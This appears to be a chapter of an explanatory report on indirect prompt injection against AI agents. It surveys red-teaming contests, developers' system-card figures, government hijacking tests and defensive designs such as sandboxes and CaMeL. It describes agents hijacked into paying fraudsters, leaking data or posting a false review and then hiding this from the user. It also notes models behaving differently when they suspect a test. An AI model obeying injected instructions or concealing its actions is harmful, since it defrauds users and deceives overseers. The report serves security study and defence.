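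Even when fewer than 1% of attack emails succeed, a large share of attackers can still get through. Abdelnabi and colleagues measure this with a team success rate, the share of teams attempting a level that eventually solved it. On the most complex task, where the assistant also had to copy a figure from another email, 60% of teams attacking GPT-4o-mini beat a text filter, 53% beat marking, and 32% beat a language model that judged each email. About 17% of teams got through even with all the defences running together. Successful teams also failed more times against the better defences, averaging 89 failed tries against the text filter and 506 against the judge, though the numbers varied enormously.

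The organisers then strengthened the defences and reopened the contest for five weeks. This time nobody beat all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues, however, report that their attacks got through even when several filters were combined. The contests differ in how much attackers could see, which may explain much of the disagreement. The second phase of LLMail-Inject also drew only about a quarter as many submissions as the first. Because the organisers changed the filter, the judge, the system prompt and several other things at once, nobody can tell which change mattered. The attackers' aim was also narrow, since every level required only getting one email sent.

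### The Agent Red Teaming contest

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a much bigger contest on agents with no added defences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 simulated jobs, each with rules for the agent to follow. For example, an assistant at a clinic must not show one patient another's records. Participants could attack by chatting with the agent or by planting text in data it would read. They did not know which of the 22 models they were attacking. An automated judge ruled on each claimed success, and experts at the British and American government AI institutes heard appeals.

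Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get models to break their rules, and over 62,000 of those attempts, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every kind of scenario.

Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden disclosures or text, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Zou and colleagues calculated these rates per user session, which is presumably why their overall figure of 12.7% is so much higher than 3.4%. Some of the gap between indirect and direct attacks may reflect where participants chose to use each type of attack, but it is large enough to suggest that developers had done more to protect agents from hostile users than from hostile documents.

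### Attacks that the user does not notice

If an agent pays a fraudster and then reports the payment, the accounts manager has a chance to ring the bank. Gray Swan's next big contest on agents, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, therefore required participants to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) presents the results.

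The contest ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8). Each scenario began partway through an ordinary task and had one place where the attacker could insert text, such as a product review or a comment in a code repository. The harmful action always resembled the agent's task. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping agent to post a five-star review, and the attacker tries to make it post a one-star review and tell the user it posted the five-star one.

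A program, a language model, or both judged whether an attack had worked. The program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included whether the reply revealed the attack. Every score had to pass a threshold of 7, which the team carried over from earlier contests without tuning. In 32 scenarios, an attack had to satisfy both judges. Seven scenarios used only the program and so did not score concealment, and two used only the language model.

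An attack can count as "concealed" here even though the agent's log would still show the harmful action, and a monitor that read the log might catch it. Dziemian and colleagues argue that such logs are too long for most users to check, which is surely true for an accounts manager with a backlog.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for the other two Claude models were 1.0% and 1.3%. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios (the other four belonged to a trial round) and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.8% of attempts), followed by those that operate a computer (3.1%) and those that write code (2.5%).

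These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed the judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% rate. Claude Opus 4.5's reply passed in 24% of such cases, so it took the harmful action roughly four times as often as its headline rate implies. In the rest of those cases, the reply revealed some sign of the attack or failed another criterion. Part of that model's advantage therefore comes from what it tells the user afterwards, which helps only if the user can still undo the action.

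Dziemian and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Some conditions made attacks easier. Attackers saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action they had to trigger, including details that a real outsider would need to find out separately. The organisers also had model providers switch off the filters that normally protect some of these models, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Other conditions made attacks harder, since each attacker had a single turn and could not build up to a request over several messages. In addition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and the team ran each attack only once per model.

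The paper calls its rates an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. That is reasonable for the average attempt under these conditions, but not for the best attackers, because the contest's rates average their successes with thousands of failures by beginners.

The developers of several tested models helped design the contest, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed it. Their involvement is unlikely to have biased the ranking, because participants saw the models under random false names, but it may have influenced the choice of scenarios.

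Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the contest every quarter with new models. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page lists no results from a later round. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company had reopened its arena with $300,000 in prizes.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attacker often does not know which model a target uses. To find out how much this matters, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena against all 13 models and two others.

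The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but never on Claude Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025, and also that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government centre that helped to analyse the Arena, also stresses that attacks carry over from strong models to weak ones and not the other way round.

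*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), the lead author's summary for Gray Swan, concludes that an attacker who can compromise the most robust model can probably compromise all the others. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on 44 attacks, more than half of which failed on at least one other model. Participants could also adapt a successful attack for the next model, which would make attacks seem to transfer between models more than they do.

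Some attacks also worked across tasks. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical texts that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The contest removed only exact copies, so each small variation counted as a new success. The count of successes is therefore not a reliable measure of how many separate weaknesses a contest found. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks may contain the same one repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

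LLMail-Inject's emails also worked on models that the contest had not used. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them, the emails succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign and 23% on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a different job, analysing data files, the same texts still worked 37% of the time. More recent models seem to resist better. Of 500 new attacks that a language model wrote from a summary of the contest's techniques, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. However, the researchers did not refine the attacks that failed, so these low figures are weak evidence of how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

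### Whether more capable models resist better

Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between reasoning ability and resistance to attack across the Arena's 13 models. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31. More capable models were therefore slightly harder to attack, but a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini (8.5% against 4.8%). Zou and colleagues found much the same in the earlier contest, where GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

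Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between capability and resistance to attack, but the data do show that capability is a poor guide to choosing between developers. Among the Claude models, however, the largest resisted best and the smallest worst. Dziemian and colleagues infer that training methods matter more than general ability. That is plausible, but developers do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

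Models can also improve quickly from one version to the next. The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because 344 of the attacks came from people who had been targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had yet had a chance to attack Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why a rate per attempt is not a rate of incidents

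The Arena's overall success rate is 3.2% if one counts every attempt. It is 12.8% if one counts only the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging, which they did after seeing how the agent had responded. Neither figure tells the building firm how often it will lose money. For that it would need something like

incidents = hostile messages received × share that reach the agent × share of those that succeed × share that no later check stops.

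The Arena measured the third term, under conditions unusually favourable to the attacker, but not the first, which depends on how many criminals target the firm. According to Dziemian's summary, 0.5% is alarming because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But nearly all of those inputs will be ordinary emails and web pages that contain no attack, so the success rate doesn't apply to them.

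Repeated tries also raise an attacker's chances. If each try had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 tries would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real tries are not independent, because attacks never succeed on some tasks and succeed repeatedly on others, so the overall chance rises more slowly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which one try succeeded 3.1% of the time and fifteen tries 20.0%, while independent tries would have given about 38%.

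Persistence did help attackers in the Arena, however. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. An attacker who has found a working text can also reuse it, with a better chance of success than an average attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A fraudster could send such a text to every firm that uses the same assistant.

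A long run of failed attacks also needs careful interpretation. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. This is encouraging evidence about how a current type of agent handles real outsiders, but the agent had explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands from emails. Unlike an invoice assistant, it also did not have to act on legitimate requests from the people who emailed it. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

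## What developers and governments measure in current models

Contest results tend to come out months after the models they cover, and the contests often run with the developers' filters off. The building firm would be buying a current model with those filters on. The most detailed figures for that setup are in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Government institutes also run tests, but fewer.

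### Anthropic's results by type of agent

Anthropic breaks down its results in more detail than other large developers, so its Claude models are the easiest to follow through 2026. The February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that attackers succeed more often when they can keep trying. According to the news site VentureBeat, a single attempt in one set of tests succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

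Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compared how well that model and Opus 4.8 resisted attacks in three types of agent. Coding agents write and run software, computer-use agents operate a machine through its screen, and browser agents work on web pages. Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves with practice, attacked the coding and computer-use agents, with 200 tries per scenario. Professional testers supplied the attacks on browser agents, with ten tries per scenario.

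Anthropic ran each test with and without safeguards. In the coding and computer use tests, the safeguards were "probes", which inspect each tool result and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser tests used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Both models had "thinking" on, so they reasoned in writing before acting.

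| Agent | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

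Without safeguards, attempts on Opus 5 succeeded roughly 8 to 13 times less often than attempts on Opus 4.8. Both models faced the same scenarios, which makes this comparison much more reliable than comparing either one with the February figures for Opus 4.6. Among the safeguards, auto mode stopped almost every browser attack on Opus 4.8, while the probes only modestly improved its computer-use results.

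Newer versions do not always perform better. VentureBeat notes that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding, which Anthropic acknowledged in the system card. A good result for one type of agent also does not guarantee good results for others. In June, Anthropic reported that its more powerful Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. A month later, browser attacks on the same model succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards.

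The browser result for Opus 5 drew the most attention. The news site The Decoder described the model as nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software. The absence of successful attacks was mostly due to auto mode, which had already cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 to one in 1,290 attempts. The attacks may also have been outdated. By September, Anthropic was using a version of the test with 110 scenarios. It said it had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, nobody had tailored them to Opus 5 or to auto mode. Alongside these rates, Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions.

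### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The invoice assistant mostly calls tools, such as a mailbox and a bank. To test agents like this, Anthropic relies on the Gray Swan benchmark, which replays attacks from Gray Swan's arena contests. The July version has 28 scenarios covering tools, coding and computer use, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models.

If *k* attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the earlier formula for repeated tries becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the probability that at least one succeeds. The table compares this prediction with the measured results.

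| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have had safeguards that Opus 5 lacked, in which case the table understates the gap between the models themselves. OpenAI's smaller variants did worse than Sol, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Muse Spark had the lowest rate among other developers' models, at 16.5%.

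All three measured values are lower than predicted. Rounding cannot explain this, even for Opus 5, because the lowest true rate that rounds to 0.2% would still give a prediction of 2.2%, above the measured value. As in the arena contests, the likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

Suppose that attacks on a model succeed 14% of the time in 22 scenarios out of 100, and never in the other 78. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.22 × 14%, or about 3.1%, which matches Sol's. Fifteen attempts at each scenario would break about 90% of the weak ones, or roughly 20 out of the 100, which also matches Sol's measured figure. Other distributions would fit equally well, but in all of them some scenarios are much weaker than others.

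The computer-use tests on Opus 5 directly show that risk varies between scenarios. Without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where attacks worked about 7.5% of the time. If the risk had been the same everywhere, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about nine scenarios. The February results for Opus 4.6 are consistent with this. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach a 79% success rate, but the attacker needed 200.

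An average can therefore mislead a buyer in either direction. If the firm handles invoices much as in the one weak scenario, its risk per hostile message is many times the published rate. Otherwise, the risk may be close to zero. The firm cannot tell from the averages which case applies. The benchmark also replays a fixed set of attacks, so a fraudster who adapts should do better by the fifteenth try.

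### A stronger attacker

Whether a scenario counts as weak also depends on the attacker. On 1 September, less than six weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 that includes a retest of Opus 5 against new attacks.

Gray Swan enlarged its benchmark to 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios. On this version, the success rate against Opus 5 was 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% within 15, about double the July figures. The rates for Fable 5.1 were lower, at 0.1% and 1.0%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and none for tools. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 9.2%, and most fell between 24% and 53%.

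The coding results changed far more. Gray Swan had trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares the new version with the earlier one on the same 40 scenarios, with thinking on.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
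| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

The stronger attacker broke all 40 scenarios on Opus 5, with or without probes. These included 27 that a weaker attacker had failed to break in July after 200 attempts each. Resistance to the July attacker did not show that the model would resist stronger ones.

Anthropic calls the new test a useful stress test but says it assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios used for scoring, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection if they keep trying. Both points are fair, and 90.9% is not the chance that a given hostile file will hijack a coding agent. But anyone can buy access to a popular coding agent and practise on their own copy, where the victim will not see the failures. The true risk from a skilled attacker probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between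 the results for the two versions of Shade.

The September card also showed that a safeguard against misuse had made hijacking easier. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a request that might help with cyberattacks, they can pass it to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to hijack. Coding scenarios often trigger these classifiers. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. This rerouting probably explains why the same attacker did better against Opus 5 in September (2.7%) than in July (0.56%). Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

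All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. That is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and Fable 5.1 might have been hijacked by some of those. Some attacks did succeed against Opus 5 itself.

Gray Swan also found that earlier runs of the newest Claude models that it had labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. In July, Anthropic had reported that computer-use attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.39% of the time without thinking. The corrected figure is 3.57%, about nine times as high, with successes in four scenarios rather than one.

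Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. According to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for Anthropic's new models again has a section on prompt injection.

### Government tests of agent hijacking

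The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking". It first used the AgentDojo benchmark to test agents powered by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that these models were "far more susceptible to agent hijacking attacks" than leading American models.

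Results had changed by July 2026, when CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI used HijackEval, a private benchmark that developers cannot train on. An agent works in a simulated office, and the attack is hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination of model, attacker's goal and hiding place, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice cases, picked the most effective, and measured its success on fresh cases. This gives the attacker a realistic amount of preparation. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

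CAISI then ran an automated attacker that searched for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than the American closed models. This second test was narrow, with one attacker goal, one place to hide the attack, and five runs per model, so CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

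The American models also ran with their developers' safeguards, while the Chinese models ran on CAISI's servers with no added safeguards. This is a sensible comparison for a firm building on a downloaded model, because the firm gets no safeguards unless it builds them. But the comparison cannot show whether the American models were better trained or merely better protected.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, compares models without added defences. Reflection ran its new model, Beam, and ten rivals in the same agent software on versions of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, using one fixed attack in which the attacker's text posed as a message from the user.

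| Open-weight model | AgentDojo version | AgentDyn version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

On this evidence, Chinese models are no longer generally easier to hijack with known attacks. DeepSeek's hijacking rate fell from 17.9% to zero between two versions of the same model. Training on the public attack may explain part of these gains, and American closed models were still harder to hijack in CAISI's adaptive test.

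Reflection also tested a short standing instruction telling the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any commands in them. The instruction cut the attack success rate on Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1% in the AgentDojo version, with no loss of benign utility. GPT-OSS-120B improved less, and attacks still succeeded in 11.6% of its AgentDyn cases. Reflection notes that these results cover one fixed attack. In a separate test it commissioned from Gray Swan, individual attempts on Beam rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated attacker could still succeed in most scenarios.

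The UK AI Security Institute has contributed to this work mainly as a partner. It helped Gray Swan and CAISI build the arena benchmark, but its separate tests in the Opus 5 card measure cyberattack skills and alignment. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise assesses how the model could help an attacker rather than how well it resists attacks.

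CAISI does not sell models, but it does have an interest in the results. NIST describes the centre as part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". That interest makes CAISI's favourable findings on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, more persuasive. It is also a reason to examine the test set-up more closely when CAISI finds that Chinese models are weak.

### What developers disclose

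TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an August update to the GPT-5.6 card, in which OpenAI reports averages from its own tests. Direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Gray Swan's benchmark ranked the three in the opposite order, with Luna the easiest to attack and Sol the hardest, so a buyer's choice among them would depend on which test they used. Both results may be right, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

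An earlier OpenAI disclosure consisted of one robustness score, 0.963. VentureBeat warns against comparing it with Anthropic's 31.5% for browser attacks on Opus 4.8. The OpenAI score measures resistance to known attacks on one type of agent, so a higher score is better. The Anthropic figure is an attack success rate from a harder test.

Other companies disclose less:

- xAI gives a single figure in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo. That is high for a 2026 model, although xAI's set-up may differ from other people's.
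- Google announced a white paper on protecting Gemini 2.5 from indirect injection in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). For Gemini 3, VentureBeat found claims of stronger resistance with no number attached. The risk domains in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) include cybersecurity and harmful manipulation but not prompt injection.
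- Meta gave no figure in its card, according to VentureBeat, and Z.ai reported no agent security results for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI.

Some of the most detailed public figures on Google's and OpenAI's models come from a competitor's system card. Reflection, unusually, reports benign utility alongside every attack success rate. These companies publish results for injection attacks but no equivalent results for backdoors.

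A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. It chooses the attacker, the scenarios and the rivals to include, and it can leave out a test that went badly. But it also has access that outsiders lack. Anthropic switched off probes that always run in its product Claude Cowork, so it could measure the model without them. It could also count the requests that an older model, Opus 4.8, had answered. Without that count, outsiders would have blamed Fable 5.1 for Opus 4.8's failures.

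The companies published some unflattering results. Anthropic reported the 90.9% figure, and Reflection's table shows five rivals beating Beam on both tests. These disclosures make the companies' other results more believable, though outsiders can't know what went unpublished. Gray Swan's involvement adds only limited credibility because developers are its customers.

Testing by the developer also does not show whether a model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a tool that reads the model's internal state found that in 43% of the transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites this figure and argues that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changes as a result. Those audits concern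 alignment rather than prompt injection, but an agent might also be warier of an invoice staged for a test than of a real one.

Government testers could in principle have the same access as a developer while remaining independent. When CAISI measured the capabilities of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its GLM-5.2 assessment, it used versions with the system safeguards disabled. It used the public versions in the hijacking tests, so those results do not show how much of the resistance came from the American models themselves and how much from the safeguards around them.

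## Agent designs that limit what a hijacked model can do

Filters and training make a model harder to fool, but persistent attackers still find texts that fool it. Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and to limit what it can do next. Currently, a hijacked assistant at the building firm could transfer up to £10,000 to anyone.

### Ordinary precautions

The oldest precaution is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. The building firm could have its bank refuse any transfer from the assistant's login that is over £2,000 or goes to an account not on the firm's list of payees. The bank enforces both limits, so they hold whatever the model does.

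An agent's commands can also run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that exposes only chosen files and network addresses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Some products leave sandboxing off by default, as the security firm Sophos notes of OpenClaw.

A sandbox can also limit outgoing traffic to a list of permitted destinations, so that stolen data can't be sent anywhere else. But the list doesn't restrict what the agent sends to those destinations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the agent is allowed to send email at all, an injection can make it email a secret in a plausible message.

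Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, measured how sandboxes trade safety against usefulness. They tested an agent powered by GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and 19 attacks based on those tasks, running each three times. Once the model had read the hostile text, the attacker dictated everything the model wrote, so better wording could not have made the attacks stronger.

With nobody approving actions, agents in a sandbox that allowed everything completed 94% of task runs, and every attack that reached the model succeeded. In a sandbox based on Claude Code's settings, agents completed 76%, and the sandbox let through 3 of 39 attacks. The strictest sandbox, with read-only files and almost no network access, stopped every attack, but agents completed only 47% of task runs.

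### People who approve without reading

Many firms prefer to have a person confirm each risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a software blog, testers in Anthropic's comparison caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while a classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, and people may take more care with their own bank account than with a test. Still, the drop suggests that each prompt makes the next one less useful.

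Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so people apparently do read some requests. They may reject plans because plans contain more to disagree with than other requests do, but it still seems wise for a firm to ask users for approval rarely, and about decisions that matter.

What the person approves also matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes an agent whose owner, Alice, approves a reply to an email. If her approval unlocks the "send" tool for one use, an injection can use it to send a message containing her private data, and her own reply never goes out. The injected message fails if her approval covers only the exact message she approved. The building firm's approval screen should therefore fix the amount and the account number, and the software should refuse any transfer that differs.

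### Keeping dangerous abilities apart

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. He advises against ever combining all three. Users can do so by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, and a single connector for the code-hosting site GitHub provided all three. It could read public comments that anyone could write, read private code, and publish changes. Even a request to load an image can send stolen data to an attacker, because the data can be included in the image's address.

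Willison's rule is about stolen data, whereas the building firm has more reason to fear stolen money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Within one session, an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

The invoice assistant has all three. The firm could accept invoices only from known suppliers, though that fails when a fraudster breaks into a supplier's mailbox. It could also have the assistant prepare payments for the accounts manager to confirm. Meta concedes that the manager might confirm payments without checking them, and that the rule suits background work badly because such work is meant to run without stopping for a person.

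Meta also lets an agent swap one pair of properties for another in mid-session. For example, it might browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Dongol's work shows when a switch like this is safe. He compares the agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if, for any two possible values of a secret,

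attacker can tell them apart using the agent ⇒ attacker could tell them apart using the twin.

Dongol shows in a machine-checked proof that an injection reveals nothing beyond what the task itself would reveal, provided the controls permanently withdraw every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys.

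In Meta's example, the agent can still communicate while it browses, so by Dongol's analysis, withdrawing the tools later is safe only if the agent's memory held nothing private at the start. The theorem also covers only leaks, not injections that make an agent pay the wrong person without revealing anything.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Withdrawing a tool for the rest of a session is crude, since an assistant that loses its bank access on opening the first invoice can't pay anyone. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead decides about each action separately. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The system works as follows:

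1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract an address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools and must answer in a set format, in this case an email address.
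4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, as does anything derived from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. If the address is not one that the user already trusts, the system can ask.

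An instruction hidden in the email may well fool the quarantined model, but the most it can do there is change the address. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023 without the labels, and DeepMind's researchers pointed out that in that version, the message would have gone to an attacker if the address had been changed.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the program and that no tool call runs if it violates the policy. Both guarantees hold however well the attacker words the text, which is CaMeL's main advantage over a filter.

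The guarantee still depends on other parts of the system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the user's request, the system prompts and the output of some tools among the things that CaMeL trusts. CaMeL also relies on a planning model that has not been compromised, for example by a backdoor, and on honest tool descriptions. *SPA* warns that a malicious supplier could use these descriptions to bias the plan. Above all, someone has to write correct policies and keep them up to date. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge this burden, and Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users could manage it.

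Even when an agent's program is fixed, an attacker may influence which branch it takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear there. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 in AgentDojo. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent down a branch that clicks on it, without adding any step to the plan. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without these restrictions.

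### What the guarantee costs

DeepMind's paper describes CaMeL as effectively solving AgentDojo. A later paper, *SecureClaw* (2026), reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their set-up, which may have caused some of the failures.

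*SPA* better isolates how much its security checks reduce task completion, because it compares the same system with and without them. Like CaMeL, SPA fixes a plan before reading anything, and then tracks labels through it. Turning on the label checks cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate plans use outside information to decide something important, which the checks reject.

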